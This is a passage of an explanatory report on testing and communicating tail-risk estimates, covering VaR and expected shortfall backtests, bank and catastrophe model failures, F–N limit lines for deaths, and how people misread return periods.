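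Pooling many insurers gives fewer independent tests than there are insurers, because one hurricane can push dozens of them past their tail figures in the same year. A less extreme point on the curve is easier to test, since a correct 10-year loss should be exceeded about three times in thirty years. But this checks only the part of the curve that covers ordinary bad years. In the four-event example, event A would occur about three times in thirty years, which would provide no evidence about event D.

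Modellers can also test a model's components by comparing simulated wind speeds with weather-station records, and damage ratios with claims. These checks can expose a bad vulnerability curve long before anyone could reject the model's estimate of the 200-year loss, but modellers must still rely largely on judgement for the frequency of the worst events.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

Supervisors may also want to know which of two forecasters is better. They can give each forecast a penalty score that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. The score should be chosen so that forecasters expect the lowest average when they report what they believe. A statistic is elicitable if such a score exists for it. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and absolute error is one for the median, so both are elicitable.

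VaR is also elicitable. Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve problem provides a suitable score. At the 99% level, the score is the forecast plus 100 times any amount by which the loss exceeds it. For the largest of the four events, the average score is lowest when the forecast is 10, the true 99% VaR.

Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that expected shortfall has no such score. At the 90% level, ES is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Suppose one risk always loses 10, so its ES is 10. Another loses 20 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing, so its ES is also 10. If such a score existed, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest average penalty for either risk. If a coin toss decides which risk applies, the average penalty for any forecast is halfway between its averages for the two risks, so 10 would still have the lowest. But the combined risk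 loses 20 with a probability of 2.5% and 10 with a probability of 50%, so its worst tenth averages 12.5. No score can therefore give the correct ES the lowest average penalty in all three cases.

Forecasting VaR and ES together avoids the problem. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2016) proved that honest scores exist for the pair under mild conditions. The reserve problem gives an intuition for this, because the average penalty at the true VaR equals the ES. Once a forecaster has stated a VaR, the stated ES can be compared with the average penalty at that VaR.

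An honest score rewards honest forecasts only on average, and when losses are rare it can take many years for that average to emerge. Suppose two modellers compete to forecast the 99.5% VaR of the largest of the four events. One reports the correct 100 and the other reports 10. In 81% of thirty-year contests neither C nor D occurs, and the second modeller wins with an average penalty of 10 against 100. The first modeller still wins in the long run, because a single C would add 600 to the second modeller's average.

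### Three tests for expected shortfall

Bankers learned of Gneiting's result as the Basel Committee was preparing to replace VaR with ES, and many concluded that ES could not be backtested. Acerbi and Szekely (2014) responded with three tests in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*. Each test statistic has an expected value of zero when the model is right and a negative expected value when the model understates the risk.

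- **Size alone.** The first test takes the days with losses beyond VaR and compares the average loss with the forecast ES. It ignores how many such days there were, so a separate test of VaR has to come first.
- **Size and number together.** The second test adds up the losses on those days and compares the sum with what the model implied for the whole period.
- **The whole distribution.** The third test finds where each day's result ranked in that day's forecast distribution, then uses those ranks to estimate what the ES should have been.

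If the forecast ES is the same every day, the second test is:

Z = 1 − (sum of losses on days beyond VaR) / (T × (1 − α) × ES)

Over 250 days at the 97.5% level, the expected number of days beyond VaR, T × (1 − α), is 6.25. Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of $100 million and has ten such days with an average loss of $120 million. The losses total $1,200 million, the forecast implied $625 million, and Z is therefore −0.92. Acerbi and Szekely found that, for most shapes of tail, a cut-off of −0.7 gives false alarms about 5% of the time and a cut-off of −1.8 about once in 10,000. With very heavy tails, the stricter cut-off would have to be around −4.4 to keep the same rate.

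Simulations of 250 days compared the tests with Basel's VaR count, with each set to raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. When true losses were 22% larger than a fairly heavy-tailed model predicted, the second test detected the error in 52% of simulations and the VaR count in 37%. The fault that matters most for catastrophes is a model with the right 97.5% VaR but far too light a tail beyond it. The test of size alone detected this fault in 73% of simulations and the VaR count in 25%. No test was best in every case, and both the second test and the VaR count rarely detected some faults.

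Acerbi and Szekely argued that elicitability matters for choosing among models, not for testing one. Supervisors have to decide whether each bank's model is acceptable, not rank the models. They do this by counting exceedances, and had never used VaR's honest score for it. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) likewise write that traditional backtests check whether estimates are correct, while elicitability helps compare and rank forecasts.

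The critics were partly right that ES cannot be backtested. Acerbi and Szekely (2017), in *General properties of backtestable statistics*, later proposed a formal definition under which a backtest may use only the statistic and the outcomes, and ES is not backtestable by that definition. Their own second test also needs VaR forecasts to identify which days to count. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, offer a test that takes only ES forecasts, though it relies on a joint regression for VaR and ES. In practice, a bank can test its ES if it also records its VaR, which it has to calculate anyway. All of these tests need a supply of tail days, and a catastrophe insurer, unlike a bank, does not get them every year.

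### Too cautious, then far too low

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on banks' own models. It used the daily trading results and 99% VaRs of six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceedances over about 3,640 bank-days, compared with the roughly 36 expected if their models were accurate.

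Fourteen of these exceedances came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Losses exceeded VaR on 3.6% of bank-days in those three months and on fewer than 0.1% in the rest of the period. The exceedances were also large. At one bank, the average loss beyond VaR was more than three times the average VaR.

For most of the period, the VaRs were too high to be much use as a measure of risk. At four of the six banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. The reasons Berkowitz and O'Brien give include that trading results contained fee income, which the models left out, and that some banks calculated VaR separately for parts of the portfolio and added up the figures, which gives no credit for diversification. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds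 that supervisors penalize banks for having too many exceedances but not for having too few.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a much simpler forecast, a GARCH model that used only each bank's past daily results, not its holdings. GARCH raises expected volatility after large gains or losses and lowers it after calm days. The model's VaRs were lower on average than those of five of the six banks, yet losses exceeded them on only about 1% of days, and the exceedances added up to about as much as those of the banks' own VaRs. During the 1998 crisis, the GARCH VaRs rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceedances, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%.

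O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR, and average VaRs were about twice the true 1% loss. Afterwards, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Over the whole period, the exceedance rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, so a simple count would have passed them, but the test for clustering rejected them all.

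The main cause was slow adjustment. The banks estimated risk from one to five years of market history, about three on average, so several months of turmoil changed the estimate only gradually. The failure came from the models' design rather than bad luck, because they left almost no room for a sudden change in volatility. GARCH forecasts also had too many exceedances in the crisis, but these were not clustered. O'Brien and Szerszeń also estimated ES with a related method. Those estimates were reasonably close to the average loss beyond VaR before the crisis but too low during it. A later study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks' VaRs were too cautious again once the crisis had passed.

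In an extreme case, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceedances at 99% in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would have had fewer than one in that quarter and about 21 in the eight and a half years before it. Over the whole period, roughly 2,200 trading days, 16 exceedances is an unremarkable total. Credit Suisse had seven in the same quarter, and Bear Stearns had ten at the less strict 95% level, where about three would be normal. Bear Stearns collapsed the following March, but *Exceptions to the rule*, published by Risk.net, argues that exceedances could not predict which banks would fail or get into distress. One reason is that a VaR for trading losses leaves out other dangers, such as lenders refusing to renew a bank's short-term loans.

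### Five lessons from real disasters

Catastrophe models have no comparable series of results, only a few large events that each need their own diagnosis. An event may be a bad draw, meaning that the model included it at a reasonable rate and it happened to occur, or it may expose a missing mechanism, a way of losing money that the model left out. In the four-event example, event D next year would be a bad draw, while the more costly event E, which isn't on the list, would expose a missing mechanism.

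For the few models that existed in 1992, Hurricane Andrew was mostly an unlikely outcome rather than a sign of error. AIR's early estimate was not far below the final cost. Insurers' own rules of thumb, such as doubling the largest past loss, left out the growth in the number of houses on the coast since that loss.

When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, catastrophe models already included many storms of its strength on the Gulf coast, but they did not adequately represent the levee failures that flooded about 80% of New Orleans. Insurers eventually paid around $41 billion, well above most of the modelling firms' first estimates. Part of the gap came from demand surge, the rise in repair costs as the whole region competed for builders.

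The Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 was a clearer case of a mechanism missing from the models. It reached about magnitude 9 on a part of the plate boundary where Japan's official hazard assessment had expected about magnitude 8 at most. Most commercial models of Japanese earthquakes also left out tsunami damage.

Models can also change sharply without a new disaster. In 2011 RMS released a new version of its American hurricane model, based partly on claims from recent storms such as Hurricane Ike in 2008, which had caused damage far inland. Modelled losses roughly doubled for some insurers, although their policies had not changed. Much of the old 100-year loss had rested on the model's assumptions.

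Two firms' models can also give loss estimates for the same portfolio that differ by a factor of two. If doubling a loss cuts its probability to a quarter, the 200-year loss in the lower model is the 50-year loss in the higher one. The earlier table shows that thirty years of results would probably not settle which firm is right.

Models disagree about the size of losses as well as their frequency. Within weeks of the January 2025 fires that destroyed more than 16,000 buildings around Los Angeles, the main modelling firms published estimates of the insured loss that ranged from $20 billion to $45 billion, although the burned area was already known. The very strong winds after a dry autumn were bad luck, and one event can't show how often to expect another. But the models were also at least partly missing the spread of fire from house to house through dense suburbs, which is harder to model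 than burning brush.

### Who gains from a low figure

A higher modelled loss can cost an insurer money, because it may have to buy more reinsurance, hold more capital or turn away customers. An insurer with several models available therefore has a reason to prefer the one with the lowest estimate. This creates a downward bias even if each model is right on average. If three such models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30% of the true figure, the lowest estimate will on average be 25% too low.

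*Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) concludes that the Basel II rules also gave banks an incentive to switch between models, and that the capital penalties were apparently too weak to make them choose the most reliable one. This can be consistent with the overcautious VaRs in the American studies, because a high VaR costs a bank little until the VaR reaches a limit.

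In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, exceeded its VaR limit after building up a huge position in credit derivatives. At the end of that month the office switched to a new VaR model, which put its average VaR for the first quarter at $67 million, compared with $129 million under the old model. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank did not mention the switch when it published its first-quarter results on 13 April, and disclosed it only on 10 May, in the call that revealed the trading loss. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

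Neither VaR figure could have indicated a $6 billion loss, because the loss built up over months and the VaR covered a single day. A comparison with the year before would have been more useful. The office's VaR in the first quarter of 2011 was $60 million under either model. The old model would have shown readers that the risk had more than doubled in a year, but under the new one it appeared almost flat. The new model also contained an unintentional error. The bank's own review later found that its spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of the intended average, which made prices look less volatile.

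A trader can also keep the model and change the portfolio's risk. The trader in the earlier example did this within a VaR limit by selling insurance against D, and the same strategy gets past the backtest. Suppose a portfolio earns a small premium on most days and has a large loss on a random 0.5% of days. It will have 1.25 exceedances a year on average and a 99% chance of staying in the green zone. The size of the losses makes no difference, because the test counts even a loss of a hundred times the VaR as one exceedance. Testing ES would catch some of these portfolios, but only after at least one large loss.

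### What the models improved

The banks' VaRs were at the wrong level, but a manager could still learn something from their movements about whether risk was rising or falling. At three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, a higher VaR was associated with larger gains or losses the next day, even during the crisis, and these VaRs predicted the size of daily swings better than the simple benchmarks did.

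For insurers, the best evidence comes from comparing Hurricane Andrew in 1992 with Katrina in 2005. Katrina cost them about twice as much as Andrew after inflation, and two other major hurricanes, Rita and Wilma, struck the United States that same autumn. Yet fewer insurers failed than after Andrew. The most prominent failures were three Florida companies in the Poe Financial group, in 2006. The models probably helped, because insurers used them to see where they had too many policies and how much reinsurance to buy. But Florida had also set up a public reinsurance fund in 1993, and insurers had raised prices and made homeowners bear a larger share of hurricane damage, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped.

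The models also made it possible to price catastrophe risk for people outside the insurance industry. Investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, rely on a modelled probability of loss. An active market shows that buyers and sellers accept these probabilities, but not that they are right. An investor in a three-year bond has a 97% chance of getting the money back if the annual probability of loss is 1%, and a 91% chance if it is 3%.

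## Curves of deaths and the limits regulators draw on them

An F–N curve is an exceedance curve for deaths. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the average number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. Public authorities use these curves to compare hazards, and some also draw a line on the graph that a curve should not cross.

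### Reactors and meteorites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, made F–N curves famous. No American commercial reactor had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so there were no past deaths to count. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a team of about sixty people had to build the curve from smaller parts.

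The team drew event trees, which trace what can happen after a first failure, and fault trees, which break the failure of a safety system down into failed pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes. Records existed for many of these smaller failures, and the team combined their probabilities to get a frequency for each possible release of radioactivity. It then calculated the deaths for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population.

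The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, most likely without killing anyone. For a single reactor, the annual chance of an accident with at least 10 deaths was 1 in 3 million. For at least 100 deaths it was 1 in 10 million, and for at least 1,000 it was 1 in 100 million. The executive summary compared the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 with other hazards:

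| Hazard in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crashes | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fires | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Explosions | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Hurricanes | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquakes | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorites | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
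| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

These figures count only people who would die soon after the accident. According to the summary, later deaths were left out because nobody had comparable data on the long-term effects of the other hazards. But for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study's own figures imply fewer than ten early deaths and 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. Thirty years at that rate would come to about 5,000 cancers. If all of them were fatal, 100 reactors would cause an accident that deadly once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as the table shows for 1,000 deaths.

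A note under the graphs put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities and 4 for the numbers of deaths. In 1977 the Commission asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had too little data on some failures, used some wrong statistical methods, and could not properly quantify common cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. Other errors, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, made the study too pessimistic. Lewis's group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared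 Lewis's findings with the electricity industry's own reviews and argued that the probabilities were most likely too high.

In a January 1979 policy statement, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. It also told its staff not to use the curves without indicating their wide uncertainty. But even a large error might not have changed how reactors compared with other hazards. If the study had understated the frequency of reactor accidents a thousandfold, 100 reactors would still have caused 1,000 early deaths only about as often as toxic gas does.

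Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* how the accident restored WASH-1400's reputation. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Its list of accident paths had proved more useful than the height of its curve. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 years in total, so a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied only about a 2% chance of one so soon. But the accident caused no early deaths, so it could not test the curve beyond ten deaths.

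Later losses suggest that the far end of WASH-1400's curves fell too steeply. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) analysed the cost of nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2011. Above about $30 million, incidents ten times as costly were only about five times rarer. In WASH-1400, the annual chance of property damage per reactor falls from 1 in a million at $1 billion to 1 in a billion at the maximum of $14 billion, a thousandfold drop. The pattern in the recorded incidents would give about a sixfold drop over the same range. Too few recorded incidents were that expensive to establish the right frequency, but they give little support for such a sharp cut-off.

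### An anchor and a slope

WASH-1400 made no judgement about how much risk was acceptable. A regulator can make that judgement with a limit line on the same graph, as F. R. Farmer had done for releases of iodine. The usual form is:

C(N) = L / N^α

The anchor, L, is the maximum frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that the F–N curve should in principle not exceed this line anywhere.

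The Dutch criterion for sites with dangerous substances limits accidents that kill N or more people to 0.001/N² a year, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Hong Kong uses a slope of −1, so they need only be ten times rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a single point instead of a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major hazard sites to extend this point with a slope of −1, which gives 0.01/N.

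The table shows the annual frequency that each line allows. The line with the Hong Kong slope has the same anchor as the Dutch line here, so the two differ only in slope.

| Deaths | Dutch line | Slope of −1, same anchor | British point, extended | One reactor in WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
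| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

At 10 deaths, the British line allows 100 times the frequency that the Dutch line does, and at 1,000 deaths it allows 10,000 times as much. The reactor easily meets both limits that have a slope of −1. It also meets the Dutch limit at 10 deaths, but its frequency is exactly at that limit at 100 deaths and ten times over it at 1,000.

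The British line is less lenient than it looks, because in its guidance HSE assumes a second boundary a hundred times lower. If a risk falls between the two, HSE expects the company to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. At 10 deaths, the lower boundary is 1 in 100,000, the same as the Dutch limit.

If the limit line has a slope of −1, a plant that is at the limit and can have only one kind of accident has the same expected deaths per year whatever the accident's size. On the British line, that figure is 0.01. With a steeper slope, the limit on expected deaths is lower for large accidents than for small ones. The Dutch line allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill ten people, but only 0.000001 from accidents that kill a thousand. Regarding those two risks as equally bad means giving each death in the larger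 accident a hundred times the weight of a death in the smaller one.

Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, calculates the monetary losses that such weights imply. If a single death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 implies a loss of 7 trillion francs for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A slope of −3 implies 7,000 trillion, more than seventy times the world's annual output. Large accidents cause harm beyond the deaths, such as evacuations and lost confidence in the regulator, so some extra weight may be reasonable. Høj recommends estimating these effects directly instead of representing them with a slope. HSE also moved away from explicit aversion to large accidents in its guidance, after research had questioned it, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

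### Ten thousand years of buried waste

The American rule for burying nuclear waste limits an exceedance curve of radioactivity rather than deaths. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Containment requirements* (2006), in 40 CFR 191, the total amount that escapes from a disposal site over 10,000 years must have less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding the quantities in a table, and less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those quantities. A line through these two points has a slope of −2, like the Dutch criterion. An earlier proposal had set the first limit at 1 chance in 100, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *NRC and EPA Requirements for Postclosure Repository Performance*.

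No one can check a 10,000-year forecast, and the rule acknowledges this by asking for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, not proof.

The Department of Energy had to show this for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres below New Mexico. Its 1996 application kept chance separate from ignorance, much as earthquake engineers do with their families of curves. Analysts drew 300 sets of values for uncertain quantities, such as how easily fluid moves through the rock. For each set they simulated 10,000 possible futures, which differed mainly in when and where people searching for oil or gas accidentally drilled into the waste.

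Each set of values produced one exceedance curve. The certification rules required 95% statistical confidence that the mean of the curves met both limits, so a few individual curves could cross a limit without causing a failure. The rules also required enough curves to give a 95% chance that at least one lay above the 99th percentile of all possible curves, which takes about 300 random draws (1 − 0.99^300 = 95%). The mean curve was well below both limits. The Environmental Protection Agency certified the site in 1998, and the first waste arrived the next year.

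### A safer plant that fails the test

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, so the decision depends only on where the curve is highest relative to the line.

Imagine a plant with two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people and one that kills 100. The regulator uses the British line, 0.01/N. Engineers propose a safety system that would prevent all the smaller accidents but make the larger one slightly more frequent. All figures are per 10,000 years:

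| | Without the system | With the system | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill 10 | 9 | 0 | |
| Accidents that kill 100 | 1 | 1.1 | |
| Accidents that kill 10 or more | 10 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 190 | 110 | |

The system would cut expected deaths by 42%, but the plant passes without it and fails with it.

No consistent weighting of accidents can reproduce all of the line's verdicts, so a special dread of large accidents cannot justify this result. An expected-utility rule gives each size of accident a harm score, multiplies the score by the frequency, adds up the results and accepts any total up to a fixed ceiling. If 100-death accidents are the only risk, the line accepts them up to a frequency of 1 in 10,000 years, so to match the line, their total at that frequency must equal the ceiling. By the same reasoning, so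 must the total for ten-death accidents at 10 in 10,000 years. The line accepts the plant without the safety system, although its total is 1.9 times the ceiling (1 from the large accident and 0.9 from the small one), but rejects it with the system, which reduces the total to 1.1 times the ceiling. A similar case exists for a downward line of any slope.

Combining systems creates another inconsistency. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes two systems, each with a limit of 1/N. One kills 10 people every ten years on average and the other kills 100 people every hundred years, so both are at their limits. Together they should reach a doubled limit of 2/N, but their combined curve reaches at most 55% of it. A company that owned both could raise the frequency of every accident by 80% and stay within the doubled limit.

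Høj's slides indicate that two plants can be equally tolerable under a limit line with a slope of −1 even though one has about 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other. The plant with more expected deaths has a curve that follows the line all the way from 1 to 1,000 deaths, while the other has only one kind of accident, at the limit.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which is the average harm when each size of accident is scored by how bad someone judges it to be. This rule can still give large accidents extra weight, but someone has to choose that weight openly. Engineers still use both approaches. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on how reliable safety equipment needs to be, lets analysts either test each band of severity against its own limit or add up the risk and test the total.

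### Limit lines as a screen

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* defends setting a limit on risk. A rule that only balances costs and benefits sets no upper limit, and HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences would be too extreme, however small the chance.

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has the same expected deaths as killing eight people for certain. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, argues that a low expected death toll is therefore not enough to show that such a risk is negligible. A regulator using Evans and Verlander's rule could meet this objection by giving human extinction a very high harm score, but would then have to defend that score.

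The stronger defence is that regulators don't have to base their final decision on a limit line alone. HSE's inspectors used theirs mainly to decide how much analysis to demand. They roughly estimated how many people an accident at a site could kill and how often one might happen. The closer the site was to the upper boundary, the more detailed the assessment they expected, from a written description of the dangers to a full calculation. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its 50-death point. Its policy at the time was not to force companies to reduce a risk solely because one accident could kill many people, although it encouraged cheap improvements.

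For this purpose, the inconsistencies cause limited harm. A distortion by a factor of two or even seven in expected deaths is not much larger than the uncertainty in many of the frequencies, and a plant that wrongly passes by a small margin will still get a close look. The inconsistencies matter much more when a regulator uses the line to choose between two designs or to decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile, as in the example above.

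Even a screen requires plants to calculate their risks in similar ways. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that different models can give the same type of plant different levels of risk. The Netherlands standardised its methods in response, on the view that comparable results matter more than results that are correct in absolute terms. That makes sense for deciding which plants to inspect first, but less sense for a fixed limit, because an error shared by all the calculations could put many plants on the wrong side of it.

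Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) mentions F–N diagrams as a way to display them, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with tolerance thresholds set in advance. Some AI laws already specify how many deaths make an event catastrophic, but not the maximum frequency needed to place a point on the graph. Regulators also cannot simply extend an existing line to much larger losses. At a million deaths, the British line would allow one event in 100 million years, while the Dutch line would allow one in a million billion years, a frequency that no evidence could confirm.

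## What readers make of curves and return periods

People can misread even an accurate exceedance curve. Researchers have tested how well people read these curves and what they understand by phrases like "100-year flood". Most participants were members of the public, and the risks studied ranged from missing a bus to a creek flooding.

### Reading probabilities and means

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, compared nine ways of drawing an uncertain quantity. Well-educated subjects with little or no technical training estimated the mean, the probability of exceeding a given value and the probability of falling between two values. No display was best for every task. Cumulative curves, which include exceedance curves, worked well for reading off probabilities, but some people who saw only a cumulative curve severely misjudged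 the mean.

Readers can easily misjudge the mean because they can see the height of a curve at a glance but not the area under it. In the four-event example, the mean is 2.8. A reader who mistakes the 50% point for the mean gets zero, and one who picks the middle of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 1,000 gets about 32.

People with a "rusty" knowledge of statistics did no better than people with none, and even those with a good basic knowledge made more mistakes than Ibrekk and Morgan would have liked. They recommended drawing the cumulative curve directly above a density curve, which is highest where outcomes are most concentrated, and marking the mean on both.

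### Forty decisions about a bus

People can read a graph correctly and still make a poor decision with it. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested decisions directly. They recruited 408 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and asked each to make 40 decisions about when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the bus stop. The researchers paid out the coins as a cash bonus.

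Each person used one of ten displays. One was a complementary cumulative curve, which is an exceedance curve for the arrival time. Its height at any minute is the chance that the bus has yet to come. Another was a quantile dotplot, which shows the distribution as 20 or 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time. The control display gave only the most likely arrival time.

By the last decision, people shown 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than the control group. Their choices were also more consistent. People shown the exceedance curve did nearly as well, and they did better than those shown density or interval plots, which designers often consider simpler.

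Some people saw a sentence instead of a graph. It gave a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would still be on its way then. The 60% and 99% sentences worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but people given the 85% sentence did little better than the control group and hardly improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues think that a single probability suits some decisions and not others, and see no reason why 99% should always work better than 85%. A probable maximum loss has the same limitation, because it is one point on the exceedance curve, chosen before anyone knows what the reader has to decide.

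The result is encouraging for exceedance curves, but there are two obstacles to applying it to catastrophes. People saw the outcome of every choice, and with the best displays their average score rose by about 5 percentage points over the 40 decisions. Readers of a catastrophe curve can't get comparable feedback, because 40 occurrences of event D would take about 20,000 years. The bus curves also covered only minutes, whereas a catastrophe curve usually needs logarithmic axes, which may be harder to read.

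A more basic problem with dotplots is that they can omit rare events. If 50 dots represent the largest event of the year in the example, 44 are at zero, five are at a loss of 1 and one is at 10. The plot omits C and D, and with them 89% of the mean. A plot with 500 dots would include only one dot for D.

### The flood that seems to be due

The phrase "100-year flood" sounds as if such a flood comes once every 100 years. Polatel (2026), an engineer at the US Army Corps of Engineers writing in a personal capacity, has repeatedly heard people in Florida say after a "1-in-500-year" storm that they are safe for another 499 years. Some households drop their flood insurance after a large loss.

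Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested whether the wording contributes to this belief. According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, they gave 243 students information about an imaginary creek. Some saw flood levels labelled with return periods, some saw the chance of each flood as a percentage, and some saw only the letters A, B and C. Half of each group learned that a 10-year flood, or its equivalent, had happened last year, and the other half learned that the last one was ten years ago. The students then marked a line without numbers to show how likely they thought another flood was.

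When flood risk was given as a return period, students thought a flood was more likely if the last one was ten years ago, as if the next were due. When it was given as a letter, they thought a flood was more likely if one had happened last year. Percentages produced the least bias in either direction. A second experiment, with 803 people online, showed the same pattern, with no bias in the percentage group. That group still overestimated the risk, but by less than the others, and its members were not significantly less concerned about the people living by the creek.

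The students who saw only letters responded reasonably, because when nobody knows how often a creek floods, a recent flood is evidence that it floods often. Official frequencies are also estimates, and a new flood can change them. Polatel describes a river gauge with 40 years of records that has just measured a supposed 1-in-500-year flood. Once analysts add that flood to the record, the estimate might change to 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. A recent flood should therefore make people somewhat more worried, if it changes their minds at all, but return periods made the students less worried.

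The experiments used a 10-year flood, which most adults have had several chances to experience. Nobody has that kind of experience with a 500-year event, so the bias could be weaker or stronger for such an event. Still, percentages are easy to print, and these results give a good reason to prefer them.

### The chance over thirty years

A 1% yearly chance of a flood is easy to dismiss, even though it amounts to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. Polatel suggests telling residents they have "about a 1 in 4 chance" of a flood over that period. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

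In six experiments with high stakes and real payments, people were more willing to protect themselves when they saw the chance of a loss over many years instead of one. The effect lasted when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the outcome each time, so it wasn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar number.

Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, reported less encouraging results from a survey of residents of a flood-prone town, some living inside the official flood plain and some outside it. They asked about four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years and a map. They found potential problems with the 26% description. Residents preferred concrete references, and the descriptions they understood were not necessarily the ones that persuaded them to seek protection. The study was preliminary, but its respondents lived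 with the risk, unlike those in the experiments with the imaginary creek.

These results can both be right, because a format can lead people to buy more insurance without informing them better. A 1% chance each year and a 26% chance over 30 years describe the same risk, so someone who ignores the first but buys cover against the second has responded to the size of the number. That may be a good outcome if people normally neglect rare losses. But for a report meant to inform a decision, it seems safer to print both figures and name the period each time.

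### Professional readers

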